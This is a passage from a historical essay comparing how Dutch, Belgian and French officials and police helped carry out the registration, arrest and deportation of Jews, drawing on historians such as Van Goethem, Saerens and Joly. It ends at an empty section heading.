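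Lentz's card, which the municipalities issued from 1941, carried a photograph and a fingerprint on watermarked paper and was very hard to forge. His inspectorate kept a receipt for each card with a second photograph and fingerprint, so the police could check a suspicious card against the central file. Jews therefore could not easily replace or alter a card stamped with a "J". Lentz was not a member of the NSB, and his enthusiasm seems to have been for the system's quality. In April 1944, at the request of the Dutch resistance, British aircraft bombed the building that held the central file, killing about sixty people. By then the Germans had deported most of the Jews listed in the file.

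### The city of Amsterdam

More than half of the Jews in the Netherlands lived in Amsterdam, and the city administration was involved in nearly every step of their persecution. Early in 1941 the Germans were considering a closed ghetto there, and the municipal statistics office prepared a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews. The final version, dated May 1941, has become a symbol of the officials' cooperation. It was probably of little use for arrests because the dots didn't identify individual households. The police worked from names and addresses, which the city also supplied.

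On 24 April 2025 Mayor Femke Halsema apologised for Amsterdam's conduct, the city's first such apology. She spoke at the Hollandsche Schouwburg, the theatre where the Germans had held arrested Jews before deporting them. Dutch News' *Amsterdam mayor apologises to Jews for city’s “moral failure”* (2025) reports that she called the wartime authorities and civil servants "cold and formalistic" and even willing to help the occupiers. She named the registration, the municipal police and the trams that took Jews to the departure points for the camps. She also said the city had begun to help before the Germans took over its administration. Of Amsterdam's 80,000 Jewish residents, 60,000 were killed.

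In CTV News' *Amsterdam mayor apologizes for the city's role in the Holocaust*, Mayor Halsema says the city government was "not heroic, not determined and not merciful". The city also set aside €25 million for Jewish life in Amsterdam. Reactions were mostly positive, and a spokesman for one of the Jewish organisations gave a typical response, "better late than never".

The apology followed an investigation by NIOD, the Dutch institute for war, Holocaust and genocide studies, according to Dutch News' *Amsterdam mayor to apologise for city's role in WWII* (2025). In a preliminary study of 2019–2020, NIOD had already found that the city was involved in excluding Jews in several ways. Its researchers also noted that municipal departments competed for scarce resources and political room. Jeroen Kemperman of NIOD earned his doctorate in 2025 with a thesis on the municipality during the war, according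 to NIOD's *Dr. Jeroen Kemperman*. The title of the resulting book means "A Matter of Implementation", a fair description of the way many officials saw their work.

### The labour camps

In early 1942 officials began to send unemployed Jewish men to labour camps in the north and east of the country. Many had lost their jobs or businesses because of earlier measures. The Dutch state had used similar camps for unemployed workers in the 1930s, so the labour offices already had procedures for this. Robert Verwey, the secretary-general of Social Affairs, was responsible for sending nearly 8,000 Jewish men to the camps, by Bakker's figures.

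In early October 1942 Rauter had the camps emptied and the men's families arrested at home. The Germans seized more than 12,000 people and deported almost all of them to Auschwitz within the month. They made up about 12% of all Jews deported from the Netherlands, according to the EHRI chapter. Verwey's officials had gathered thousands of men where the German police could collect them without a search, and had separated them from their families, which made the families easier to threaten. The officials may have believed that they were running a harsh form of work relief.

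Hans Max Hirschfeld, the secretary-general for economic affairs, played a less direct part. His father was Jewish, but the Germans kept him in office because they valued his expertise. Bakker holds him partly responsible for the removal of Jews from business life. But German agencies directed the confiscation of Jewish firms in the Netherlands, so he was responsible for what his ministry accepted and assisted.

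### Karel Frederiks after March 1942

By 1942 most of the prewar secretaries-general had resigned or lost their posts, though not explicitly over the persecution of the Jews, and Seyss-Inquart had replaced them with pro-German officials. Frederiks, who remained in office, asked Rauter in March about the forced removal of Jews from Zaandam, Hilversum and Arnhem to Amsterdam, and about what the Germans intended to do with them. Rauter told him that German and Dutch authorities would no longer discuss the Jews and that he should stop interfering. The legal ground was that the occupier no longer considered Jews to be Dutch.

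On 11 March, Frederiks drafted a reply to Seyss-Inquart, which survives in translation as EHRI's *Concept letter by the Dutch Secretary-general of the Interior to Reichskommissar*. He first sent the draft for comment to a senior German official who had offered to advise him. Frederiks wrote that Rauter had given him the message "in the politest form" and that he would "have to obey the order issued", but that his conscience required him to object one last time.

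Frederiks had a good legal case. Jews had enjoyed equal rights since the French Revolution, and under the nationality law of 1892 they were Dutch. The Germans had not changed that law, and the rules of land warfare obliged them to respect it. Frederiks added that the measures offended the Dutch sense of justice and damaged relations with the occupier. But he had announced his obedience before making the argument, and he asked for nothing specific, so Seyss-Inquart could leave the letter unanswered without consequence.

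The deportations began four months later. At the end of July, when 6,000 people had already left, a German diplomat called Frederiks's attitude interesting in a report to the Foreign Office in Berlin. Frederiks was neither an NSB member nor a National Socialist, but he had said that the problem was a European one and that nothing could be changed in the way it was carried out. The diplomat concluded that the Dutch authorities had at least endorsed the deportations "without official objection" (translated by Lernen aus der Geschichte). German diplomats liked to send Berlin good news, so he may have exaggerated Frederiks's agreement, but the Dutch authorities did not protest when the deportations began.

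Frederiks had reasons to stay in office. He expected an NSB man to succeed him, and he still dealt with many matters that affected the whole population. Daily work with the Germans could also be pleasant. Van Setten, the historian of occupation law, told a newspaper that each ministry had several dozen German supervisors, who had to initial everything. He said most were competent professionals who respected their Dutch colleagues, and that together the two groups "kept pushy and incompetent NSB members out", as quoted by NL Times. A Dutch official in such an office could feel that he was successfully resisting the Nazis while he worked for them.

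Frederiks also gave his subordinates a rule for orders they could not reconcile with their own views. In Bakker's account, he thought that a lower official should protect himself by referring to his superior, who had taken responsibility for the order. But Frederiks no longer had a minister in the country, so for anti-Jewish measures the chain of superiors ended with the Germans.

He did use his position to save a small group. He had been pressing to exempt Jews he considered of special merit to the country, such as scholars, doctors and senior officials. In January 1943 Seyss-Inquart allowed him and Jan van Dam, the pro-German secretary-general of Education, to name around 500 people the Germans would not deport. They lived in a castle and another large house at Barneveld, in the centre of the country, and their number grew to nearly 700. In September 1943 the Germans broke their promise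 and moved the group to Westerbork, and a year later to Theresienstadt, a camp and ghetto in occupied Bohemia. Almost all of them survived.

The Barneveld group is the best argument for Frederiks's decision to stay, because a retired official could hardly have obtained the exemptions. It also shows that the Germans were still willing to discuss Jews with him when it suited them, despite what Rauter had said. But the group numbered less than 1% of those deported, and Frederiks had to choose its members by their social standing. The Germans gave up very little to keep in office the man Dutch mayors looked to for guidance. If he had resigned in March or July 1942, he might have given some of those mayors a reason to refuse. Nobody can know how many would have refused, especially as an NSB successor could have dismissed them.

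### The police

Before the war, Dutch mayors directed their own municipal police. In 1941 and 1942 Rauter reorganised and centralised the forces until they answered in practice to him alone. Most of the constables stayed on and still took their orders from Dutch superiors. Sybren Tulp, a former officer of the Dutch colonial army and a member of the NSB, became Amsterdam's police chief in 1941. Unlike most of the men under him, Tulp was an ideological collaborator.

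The Germans first tried to deport people without arresting them. In July 1942 they sent individual call-up orders, which about half the recipients ignored. They took hostages in Amsterdam and threatened to send those who stayed away to Mauthausen, but by mid-August the German Foreign Office's representative reported that filling the trains had become harder. So from early September the Germans used the regular Dutch police to fetch people from their homes.

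The arrests took place in the evening, when a curfew required Jews to be indoors. Policemen received names and addresses, went to each house, and brought the residents to an assembly point. Officials' earlier work made this fairly easy, because the register supplied the addresses and identity cards let the policemen confirm that they had found the right people. The policemen did not have to decide who was a Jew or where those arrested would be sent, and they could tell themselves that the people would be arrested anyway.

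The regular officers' reluctance, which the EHRI chapter dates to the first few weeks, probably came from the work itself. A policeman who had filled in a form at his desk in 1940, with little idea of the consequences, now had to wait in a living room while parents packed for their children. The reluctance must have been fairly widespread, because the Germans were short of police and would not have given up a large, experienced force without good reason.

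The special units that replaced the reluctant policemen took instructions directly from the German security police. Later the Germans also relied on informers and bounty hunters, and often paid them for each hidden Jew they found. The policemen's reluctance spared them some of the worst work, but it came too late and spread too slowly to stop the deportations. Rauter cleared the labour camps that same autumn, and the new units already had the Jews' addresses.

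The regular police also continued other duties that supported the persecution. In August 1942 the Amsterdam police accused a man of taking money to hide a Jewish woman. In September 1943, a year after the evening arrests began, the district commander of the marechaussee (the Dutch military police) in Groningen issued a wanted notice for two women who had escaped from Westerbork.

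## Belgium: the lesser-evil policy and the contrast between Antwerp and Brussels

The Belgian secretaries-general received their first anti-Jewish demand on 10 October 1940, six weeks after their Dutch colleagues. Harry von Craushaar, the deputy head of the German military administration, told Jean Vossen of the Interior Ministry that measures against the Jews were coming and offered the Belgians three options. They could issue the ordinances themselves, let the Germans issue them and have Vossen see that Belgian officials carried them out, or refuse any part in the matter. If they refused, the Germans would do everything themselves, though von Craushaar said they would be reluctant to.

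Belgian officials already had a general policy for German demands, the *politique du moindre mal* (lesser-evil policy), under which they made concessions to avoid something worse. Schram's *A ghetto without walls* describes how the secretaries-general had to deal with food supply, transport, inflation, unemployment and refugees in 1940. They also wanted to fill the vacuum left by the government with their own people. Eggert Reeder's military administration wanted order and a working economy too. In Schram's view, the two sides' aims largely matched, and both treated the Jews as a side issue.

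The secretaries-general decided within a day. On 11 October Vossen wrote to von Craushaar that they could not take responsibility for the measures for constitutional reasons, citing the article that made all Belgians equal before the law. He added that, in his view, Article 43 of the Hague Regulations allowed the occupier to legislate on the subject. The Belgians would apply the measures once the Germans had enacted them.

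The historian Maxime Steinberg read Vossen's letter as a real refusal. The legal scholar David Fraser and Van Goethem disagree because of the sentence about Article 43, and they are surely right, since someone refusing a demand does not usually suggest a legal basis for it. Vossen also left out Article 46, on religion and property, which bound the Germans even where Belgian law did not. Belgian officials often got their way by citing the Regulations, but they did not try this to protect the Jews.

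Von Craushaar himself had raised the possibility of a complete refusal. Van Goethem takes this to mean that the military administration would have made considerable concessions to keep Belgian officials working on everything else. The secretaries-general never tested how much it would concede.

### The hangman and the condemned man

The Germans published two ordinances on 5 November. Municipalities had to keep a card index of all Jews over 15, mark the registration on identity cards, forward a person's card when they moved, and put up signs in three languages on Jewish businesses. Jews also lost their posts in the civil service, courts, schools and press, and the Belgian state had to dismiss its own Jewish staff.

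The secretaries-general asked the Council of Legislation, a body of senior jurists, how far officials could go. Its standing committee replied on 21 November 1940 in an opinion signed by its secretary, the prosecutor Raoul Hayoit de Termicourt. The committee first stated that the ordinances violated the constitutional guarantees of equality, freedom of worship and judicial independence, so an official who participated in them would exceed his powers and break his oath.

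But the committee then argued that carrying out an ordinance did not always mean participating in it. It reasoned that someone who acted under the occupier's constraint was subjected to the measure rather than taking part in it. Municipalities could therefore keep the register as long as Jews came forward to register, and could put up the signs when the owners asked for them. Officials were not allowed to investigate anyone or take further steps to make the ordinances fully effective. This became the doctrine of passive execution, under which Belgian officials would not enact anti-Jewish measures but would apply those the Germans enacted.

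The jurists' best-known argument compares the measures to an execution, in which the hangman carries out the sentence and the condemned man only undergoes it, even if he lays his own head on the block. Schram attributes this comparison to the opinion of 21 November. Van Goethem traces it to a separate opinion that Jean Servais, a retired chief prosecutor, gave the secretaries-general on 16 November. Van Goethem's attribution is probably right, since he identifies the writer and the date.

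The comparison holds for the Jews, who registered because the ordinance threatened them with fines, prison and confiscation, but not for the town clerk, whom it did not threaten. His role was much closer to the hangman's. Van Goethem adds that a hangman has a better excuse, because his office and the law oblige him to carry out the sentence. Belgian officials had no such duty, since by the committee's own account the ordinances broke the constitution they had sworn to obey.

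The Germans needed someone to turn people's declarations into an ordered, up-to-date file, and the clerks did that work. A defender of the doctrine could reply that the clerks were passive in the ordinary sense of the word, because they wrote down what people told them at a counter. But a municipality had to wait for people to declare themselves, because it had no other way of finding out who had three Jewish grandparents.

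### The registers and the red stamp

Antwerp hired about forty temporary employees, who filled in 13,005 cards in December 1940. The city also charged Jewish owners one franc for each sign. Brussels and Liège started preparing before they had instructions. In a circular of 6 December, the Interior Ministry settled the details and asked for a report by Christmas Day. Schram writes that officials in some places made out separate cards for children under 15, which the ordinance did not require.

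The Brussels mayors wrote to the ministry on 13 December, objecting to a passage in the circular that made them look eager. They said they would apply the instructions only under constraint. Saerens (2003), in *Bruxelles et la question juive / Brussel en de joodse kwestie*, recalls once citing this letter as a sign of Brussels' more combative attitude. After reading newer research by Thierry Delplancq, he accepts that the mayors did little to obstruct the Germans. Van Goethem is harsher and thinks they were only correcting an error, using a phrase borrowed from the November opinion. Also on 13 December, the city of Brussels decided to mark Jews in its registers of births, marriages and deaths. No ordinance required this step, and the mayors had dropped it after reading the opinion.

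Saerens knows of no Belgian municipality that flatly refused to keep a register, though some seem to have stalled.

In Antwerp the opinion almost led to an open refusal. The city's chief prosecutor, Armand De Schepper, had already helped the bar identify its Jewish members, passing on ten names from the register and the Jewish community. When he received the opinion in January 1941, he realised he had gone too far. On 13 January he drafted an instruction to his deputies. If anyone in court challenged a Jewish lawyer's right to plead, they were to argue that the German ordinances were unconstitutional and that judges should not apply them.

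De Schepper never sent the draft. Three days later he asked his superior in Brussels, Charles Collard, whether the opinion applied to magistrates. The file contains no answer, and it still holds the twelve copies of the opinion he had ordered for his deputies. Van Goethem believes that a public stand by a prosecutor at this stage could have influenced many officials. De Schepper apparently talked himself out of taking one by consulting his hierarchy, as the rules required.

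From February 1941 Reeder had copies of the registers made available to the German services, and he was very satisfied with the care the Belgians had taken. On 29 July 1941 Gerard Romsée, the Flemish nationalist who had replaced Vossen, issued a circular telling the municipalities to stamp "Jood-Juif" in red ink on the identity cards of Jews, so that anyone checking a card could see that its holder was registered as a Jew. According to Schram, a simple German request was enough to obtain the circular. Romsée also pressed local authorities to report Jews who failed to come in for the stamp.

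Reporting absentees was the sort of additional step that the jurists had forbidden, so Romsée was no longer keeping even to their definition of passive execution. He was an ideological collaborator, but most of the clerks who applied his stamp were not. Their work exposed Jews to arrest at any identity check and whenever they collected ration coupons. In September 1942 the German police in Antwerp waited for Jews at the ration offices.

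### Brussels: the star and the refusal to make arrests

Brussels officials began to set limits in the summer of 1941, in a dispute that did not concern Jews. On 7 July the city's chief prosecutor, Lucien Van Beirs, wrote to its police chief that Belgian police should not make arrests on German orders. He warned that a policeman who did so without irresistible pressure would be guilty of unlawful arrest and could be prosecuted. This instruction was much clearer than any the secretaries-general issued.

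On 4 June 1942, after the instruction, the Germans asked for sixty Brussels policemen for a "general patrol", which turned out to be a roundup of hostages. The men still took part. Jules Coelst, the acting mayor of Brussels, and Jean Herinckx, the acting mayor of the suburb of Uccle, were furious.

The next day the conference of Brussels mayors, which Coelst chaired, protested against the yellow star and refused to distribute it. Coelst suggested to the Germans that Jews could hand out the stars themselves instead. So the mayors refused to lend their staff but did not try to prevent the measure.

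Coelst, a pharmacist and Catholic politician, had sometimes spoken against foreigners before the war. So had Leon Delwaide, the Catholic lawyer who became mayor of Antwerp, but Saerens notes that only Coelst had referred to "Jews" when he did so. When someone later asked Coelst why the mayors had protested against the star but not the register, he replied that at the end of 1940 they "were not as certain of the English victory".

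That answer is fairly credible because it is unflattering. Many senior Belgians in 1940 expected a German victory or a compromise peace that would leave Belgium under German influence. In November the head of the bar at Belgium's highest court worked to stop a protest on behalf of Jewish lawyers, arguing that it could endanger the country when its fate might be decided within two weeks. Van Goethem suggests that officials who expected such a peace also had little reason to fear that a Belgian court would ever try them. By June 1942 the United States was in the war and the calculation had changed.

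Between July and September 1942, Coelst refused two German requests for help in arresting Jews. The Germans' only large raid in Brussels, on 3 September, took place without the city's police, apart from two officers whose role is unclear. Coelst relied on a rule his colleagues had worked out to protect other Belgians, and Jews benefited from it.

### Antwerp: from the labour trains to the raids

Antwerp's police had no such rule. Since the summer of 1940 they had picked up and detained people for the Germans, sometimes after only a telephone call and often without knowing the reason. In January 1941 gendarmes in nearby Zwijndrecht, who had received such an arrest order, asked whether to collect a special fee, as they would under Belgian law.

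The police had already moved Jews out of the city. Between December 1940 and February 1941 they delivered 8,609 expulsion orders, nearly all to Jews, and the Germans sent about 3,300 people to the province of Limburg, mostly for manual labour. When 17 people failed to appear at the station, the Germans told the police to arrest them. Delwaide provided an old army bed store as a lock-up. De Schepper heard about the arrests in advance and did not object, and a careful police officer recorded their conversation. The paperwork listed the prisoners as "foreigners", which made the operation look like ordinary supervision of aliens.

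In June 1942 the Antwerp registry office handed out 15,000 yellow stars and made sure that people collected them. That month the first of six trains left Antwerp with Jews conscripted to build German fortifications on the French coast. Policemen delivered the call-up papers and escorted the men to the station. To the officers, the deportations to the East that summer must have seemed at first like another job of this kind.

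On 15 August the German security police asked for men for that evening. An order in the name of the chief of police, Jozef De Potter, told the stations that they "must" supply three assistant commissioners and fifty constables. It did not say what the men were for, and De Potter may not have known. Another historian of the force thinks he was away and that a subordinate used his stamp. The constables closed off the streets while German police took about 1,000 people from their homes. One constable wrote in his report that he did not know how many people, "including the women and children", had been arrested or why.

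This may have been a discreet complaint, since an arrest requires a suspected offence and an infant could not plausibly have committed one. The reports went to the mayor and to the new chief prosecutor, Édouard Baers, but neither reacted. Four days after the raid, De Potter banned political discussion on duty, possibly because his men had been discussing politics.

De Potter knew on 27 August that the Germans wanted to deport Jews. He wrote "deportation of Jews" in the margin of his order and underlined "must" twice. The Belgian police were to provide 64 men, and Erich Holm, who ran the Jewish section of the security police in Antwerp, had 90 Germans. Holm called off the raid before it had properly begun because he found that Belgian policemen had warned Jews with hastily written notes, in return for presents, and that many Jews had gone into hiding.

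The policemen who wrecked the raid may therefore have done it for jewellery or diamonds. They had planned it well, since they had to agree on the payment, learn the time of the raid and deliver the warnings. The Belgian commissioner who recorded Holm's complaint mentioned the presents in his report to the mayor but not in his report to the prosecutor. Van Goethem wonders whether he was shielding his colleagues. Holm claimed to have names and badge numbers, but Van Goethem could not establish whether the Germans punished anyone.

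Holm took revenge on the whole force. On 28 August he summoned four assistant commissioners and told them that the Antwerp police themselves would now arrest 1,000 Jews. Anyone who disobeyed would go to Breendonk, a fort south of the city that the SS used as a prison camp. The assistant commissioners consulted De Potter and passed on the order. That night their men arrested at least 1,135 people.

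The threat was serious and is the Antwerp police's best excuse, but it does not apply to the raid of 11 and 12 September, when Van Goethem finds no threat against them. The police again fetched Jews from their homes, drove them away and arrested people in the street, and the Germans took 1,422 people in just over 24 hours. Later that month, a constable guarding a ration office in the suburb of Deurne followed German instructions and detained a 33-year-old Dutch Jewish woman who had come for her coupons, and a colleague went to fetch her two children.

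In September 1944, after the liberation, De Potter wrote that he had protested to two German officials about the arrests. The military administration was in fact discussing the question, and at the end of September 1942 Reeder told the security police to stop using their own authority to order Belgian police to arrest Jews. The Antwerp force's part in the arrests seems to have ended in October, when Flemish SS men took over the search for those in hiding.

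### The refusal of November 1942

On 6 October 1942 the Germans introduced compulsory labour in Germany for Belgians. Belgian judges and secretaries-general protested almost at once. Baers, who had not acted on the police reports about the Jews, told De Potter on 16 November that any arrest not provided for in Belgian law was a crime, and confirmed two days later that this applied to every form of detention.

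De Potter, alarmed, answered with a long report on his force's arrests, including those of Jews, under the heading "duty done". He pointed out that nobody had ever told him to stop. In July 1941 von Falkenhausen had exempted policemen with scruples from making arrests. The Antwerp police had interpreted this German concession in the Germans' favour, deciding that it covered only arrests in the strict sense and not orders to fetch and hold someone, and they classed the arrests of Jews as such orders.

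On 23 November Baers and De Potter met three officials of the German military administration for nearly two hours, and the Germans gave in on every point. Belgian police in Antwerp would no longer have to help with any operation that deprived a person of liberty. Baers congratulated De Potter on his courage, and De Potter replied that he had only submitted to the prosecutor's authority.

Baers held the same office under the same law in August. The military administration might have been less accommodating then, and Holm's security police certainly were less so. But the Brussels authorities were refusing such requests that month. Baers does not seem to have regarded the arrest of Jewish families as his problem until the same methods threatened other Belgians.

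Delwaide tried to clear himself the next day. He wrote to Baers that the arrests of 28 August had taken place without his knowledge and that he would have opposed them, since it was clear that Belgian police could not act in such cases. He also admitted that he had read the police reports the morning after the arrests. He therefore had two weeks to forbid his men to take part in the September raid, but he did not.

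### Explaining the difference between the cities

| City | Share of registered Jews deported | Mayor in summer 1942 | Large German raids planned or carried out, August–September 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp | at least 65% | Delwaide, Catholic | 4 |
| Charleroi | 38% | Teughels, Rex | 1 |
| Brussels | 37% | Coelst, Catholic | 1 |
| Liège | 35% | Bologne, Socialist | 1 |

The rates and the mayors' parties come from Saerens. The number of raids comes from Van Goethem and includes the failed attempt of 27 August. The rates are shares of the Jews whom the municipalities had registered, and on that basis Saerens puts the rate for all of Belgium at about 44%. The city rates cannot be compared directly with the national death rate of 38%, because that is a share of the whole Jewish population.

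The mayor's party explains very little of the difference between cities. Charleroi had a fascist mayor and almost the same rate as Brussels, and the two largest cities both had Catholic mayors. The mayors' individual opinions mattered more. Delwaide belongs somewhere between routine compliance and ideological collaboration. He had helped to set up an adult education programme that included lectures on race by known antisemites, and his plan for a Greater Antwerp brought the VNV and Rex into the city government. De Potter, who taught professional duty at the police school, is a purer case of routine compliance.

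Local antisemitism probably also contributed. In his larger study of Antwerp, which Van Goethem summarises, Saerens found that the city's Catholic press in the late 1930s attacked Belgian Jews as well as immigrants. One Antwerp priest in eight helped Jews during the occupation, compared with one in two in Brussels. This would have made it harder for Jews in Antwerp to find a hiding place. Antisemitism explains less about how the police behaved. After the liberation, some Antwerp constables reported colleagues for insulting or beating Jews during the raids, apparently without realising that their own part in the same raids might be held against them.

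The Germans also put far more effort into Antwerp. It was the only city from which they expelled Jews to Limburg, and they sent six labour trains from Antwerp but one each from Brussels, Liège and Charleroi. Van Goethem thinks they may have wanted to clear the leading city of "Germanic" Flanders first. They also had the advantage of surprise there in August, and the Jews of Antwerp lived closer together, which made their streets easier to seal off.

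German effort is probably the largest part of the explanation, and the comparison with Liège is the best evidence for this. Liège's administration prepared the register early, and when the mayor expressed reservations about the star, his subordinates ordered its distribution the same day. Yet the city's deportation rate was slightly lower than Brussels's. A compliant city administration was therefore not enough to produce a rate like Antwerp's, and the refusals in Brussels cannot be the main reason for the lower rate there.

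But the Antwerp police helped the Germans arrest many more Jews. The three raids they joined led to about 3,550 arrests, roughly one in seven of all the Jews deported from Belgium. Holm had 90 men for the raid of 27 August, and counted on De Potter for another 64 and on the gendarmerie for more. Without this help he would have needed smaller raids or more Germans, and Reeder had none to spare in the second half of 1942.

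In 2007 the historians Rudi Van Doorslaer, Emmanuel Debruyne, Frank Seberechts and Nico Wouters published *La Belgique docile*, an investigation commissioned by the Belgian Senate. They concluded that the Belgian authorities had been docile towards the occupier and cooperated in a way unworthy of a democracy, with disastrous results for the Jews. They blamed poor legal preparation for an occupation, xenophobia among the governing class and the weakness of democratic values in the 1930s and 1940s.

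"Docile" describes the secretaries-general and the jurists of November 1940 very well. It is too weak for Antwerp, where, Van Goethem argues, the local authorities wanted cooperation rather than merely accepting it. It is also incomplete for Brussels, where officials maintained the register in 1940 but kept their police out of the raid in 1942.

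## France: the police agreements and the Vel d'Hiv roundup

In France the Germans had to ask a national government for policemen, whereas in Belgium they asked city by city and the answer depended on a mayor or a prosecutor. René Bousquet, a young career official who became head of the French police in April 1942, wanted the Germans to stop giving his men orders in the occupied zone and was prepared to make concessions in return.

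In May and August 1941, French police arrested Jews in Paris alongside German soldiers and police. The historian Laurent Joly told the Belgian remembrance association Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2021) that Vichy found these operations humiliating because Germans supervised the French police at the scene. He describes Bousquet as obsessed with the "honour" and "sovereignty" of the French administration.

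### The bargain of July 1942

When the Germans demanded 40,000 Jews of working age in June 1942, the war in Russia had reduced their military and police presence in France to its lowest level so far, Joly writes in an extract in *L'impulsion allemande, la réponse française*, a teaching text from the French association of history and geography teachers (APHG).

Bousquet met Karl Oberg, the Higher SS and Police Leader, on 2 July. Oberg's aide Herbert Hagen took the minutes, which the lawyer and historian Serge Klarsfeld quotes in *French Children of the Holocaust*. Oberg began by saying the Germans had read Bousquet's proposals for a police agreement with interest but were still studying them, which evidently meant that Bousquet would have to offer something first.

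In his opening offer, the Vichy police chief René Bousquet said Laval wanted the Germans to make the arrests in the occupied zone themselves, while French police would arrest only foreign Jews in the unoccupied zone. "On the French side we have nothing against the arrests themselves", he said, but it would be embarrassing for French police to carry them out in Paris, and Pétain personally wished to avoid this. Helmut Knochen, the head of the German security police in France, replied that Hitler insisted on a definitive solution of the Jewish question and that this principle alone would determine what the Germans did. Klarsfeld points out that Knochen had only a few hundred policemen for raids that required thousands, and that he feared public anger if Germans made the arrests.

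Bousquet gave way the same day. He agreed that French police would arrest 22,000 stateless Jews in the Paris area, a figure the two sides later reduced to 20,000, and promised to hand over stateless Jews from the unoccupied zone too. French Jews would remain free for the time being. A list of Hagen's notes in the Beate Klarsfeld Foundation's *Wherever They May Be* (1972) dates the 22,000 figure to talks at the end of June, so Bousquet's objection may have been a late attempt to avoid the Paris arrests.

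Laval told the cabinet about the matter on 3 July. EHRI's *Quote from the minutes of French cabinet meeting of July 3, 1942* includes the official minutes and handwritten notes. In the minutes, Laval orders a census of Jews in the unoccupied zone to separate the French from the foreign, and Pétain calls the distinction just and expects the public to understand it. According to the notes, the SS had asked to put tens of thousands of Paris Jews in concentration camps, and the answer was "Refused". This refusal is hard to reconcile with what Bousquet had accepted the day before. Laval also spoke of a future Jewish state in eastern Europe, to which France could send its foreign Jews without dishonour.

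He added that he was not asking for a decision, and the ministers did not discuss the subject, according to *16 et 17 juillet 1942 La rafle du Vélodrome d’Hiver* (2012) by Adam Rayski, a former leader of the Jewish resistance in Paris. The cabinet therefore never formally approved the arrests. Pétain's approval of the distinction between French and foreign Jews was enough for Laval and Bousquet to go ahead.

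On 4 July Laval confirmed the agreement, and the two sides fixed 13 July as the starting date. But the Germans gave Bousquet his formal terms only after he had carried out his side of the agreement. According to EHRI's archive entry *Application en zone occupée de la loi du 23 avril 1941*, on 5 August he was still drafting a note to Oberg about police organisation in the occupied zone, and he never sent it. Oberg announced the police agreement to the regional prefects on 8 August. His declaration recognised the French police as an independent partner against common enemies such as the communists, and said that the police would not normally have to select hostages for the Germans.

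Joly attributes the French side of the bargain to Vichy's certainty that Germany would win. Its leaders wanted to keep collaboration going, limit other German demands and get rid of foreign Jews they considered undesirable. Bousquet does not fit the definition of routine compliance well, since he negotiated the measure instead of receiving it as an order, and by Joly's account he later boasted of having "liquidated 13,000" Jews. The men he sent to make the arrests fit it much better.

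### The card file and the written orders

The Paris police prefecture already had the names and addresses of Jews in the city from an earlier census. A German ordinance of September 1940 had ordered the census throughout the occupied zone, and the prefecture registered about 150,000 Jews in Paris and its suburbs. It turned the returns into a card index at the insistence of Theodor Dannecker, the SS officer for Jewish affairs. The index became known as the *fichier Tulard* after André Tulard, the official in charge of it.

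The prefecture's files first led to mass arrests in May 1941. Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2022) describes how the prefecture sent several thousand foreign Jews individual invitations to report the next morning for an "examination of their situation". Most went, and the police interned nearly 4,000 men. In July 1942 the police could not expect the same trick to work again, so they planned to go to people's homes.

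Prefecture clerks pulled the cards of stateless Jews and of Jews from Germany, Austria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Russia, selecting women up to 55 and men up to 60. During the planning, the prefecture first proposed 24,000 or 25,000 arrests and finally about 27,400, well above the number Bousquet had promised. The officials may have been allowing for people who would not be at home.

The clerks worked in a hurry and made mistakes. According to the extracts in APHG's *Errements administratifs*, they used a "control file" from late 1941 that did not record the internment of men interned that May. As a result, about 2,500 of the cards were for people the police had already locked up. Policemen went to look for them anyway, and someone later pencilled on the cards that the men were apparently interned.

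French officials moved the operation to 16 July to avoid trouble around Bastille Day. Émile Hennequin, the director of the municipal police, sent detailed instructions on 13 July. That evening the prefecture distributed the cards to the twenty arrondissements (districts) of Paris and to the suburbs. Hennequin's men were to report the number of arrests every hour.

The orders about children conflicted. The arresting officers carried instructions dated 12 July to take children with their parents unless a relative not liable to arrest stayed in the home. The 13 July circular to the police commissioners, who ran the local stations, said that children under 16 were to go with their parents and did not mention this exception. Several commissioners used the milder 12 July wording, which let them release children to a grandmother or adult sibling without disobeying orders. Joly thinks the municipal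 police directorate probably agreed to this.

### From the front door to the stadium

At about 4 a.m. on 16 July, 1,600 teams began knocking on doors. Each team had one man in plain clothes and one in uniform, according to Région Île-de-France's *Comment en arrive-t-on là ?* (2022), a booklet on which Joly advised. The operation used about 4,500 policemen, including guards and other staff. No Germans took part, and Dannecker was away from Paris.

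The officers brought people to local assembly points. APHG's *Rafle des 16 et 17 juillet 1942* lists town halls, schools, a fire station, a gymnasium and a garage among these sites. There the police separated families from adults without children, whom they sent straight to the transit camp at Drancy. City buses took the families to the Vélodrome d'Hiver, or Vel d'Hiv, an indoor cycling stadium in the south-west of the city. The only known photograph of the roundup shows the buses parked outside the stadium.

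The prefecture had planned the arrests carefully but provided almost nothing for the people in the stadium. Some 8,000 men, women and children stayed there for up to six days without proper food, water or toilets. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Vélodrome d'Hiver (Vél d'Hiv) Roundup*, only two doctors at a time could enter, and someone had sealed the ventilation to prevent escapes. Officials should have foreseen these conditions, because France had interned German refugees in the building in 1939 and foreign women in 1940, also in terrible conditions. Between 19 and 22 July the police moved the families to Pithiviers and Beaune-la-Rolande, two camps in the Loiret, about 100 kilometres from Paris.

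### Two totals and three arrest rates

When the operation ended early in the afternoon of 17 July, the police had counted 12,884 arrests, of 3,031 men, 5,802 women and 4,051 children. Joly uses this total in *La rafle du Vel d'Hiv* (2022). Many older accounts give another police total, 13,152, which the Jewish Foundation for the Righteous breaks down into 3,118 men, 5,919 women and 4,115 children.

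The totals differ by 268 people. The lower one covers only the hours from 4 a.m. on 16 July to 1 p.m. on 17 July, according to *Les grandes rafles de Juifs en France*, a French government page from Chemins de mémoire. The police kept searching after that, so the higher total most likely includes arrests over the next few days. It counts more men, more women and more children, which fits later arrests better than a clerical correction.

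Both totals disappointed the authorities, given the number of cards. The police had 27,391 cards, all for people over 16, and arrested 8,833 adults, or 32%. Excluding the cards for men already interned, the rate was about 35%. Akadem's *La rafle du Vel’d’hiv* gives 46% because it includes the children arrested, who had no cards of their own.

Rates also varied a good deal within the Paris region, though every station had received its cards on the same evening. In an interview with CNRS News, *The Vel d'Hiv Roundup* (2022), Joly says that the police arrested 27% of the people listed in the centre of Paris, 36% in the outlying districts and 42% in the suburbs. *La grande rafle du 16 juillet 1942* (Joly, 2021) records 770 arrests from 2,675 cards in the 3rd arrondissement, or 29%.

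### Policemen, concierges and warnings

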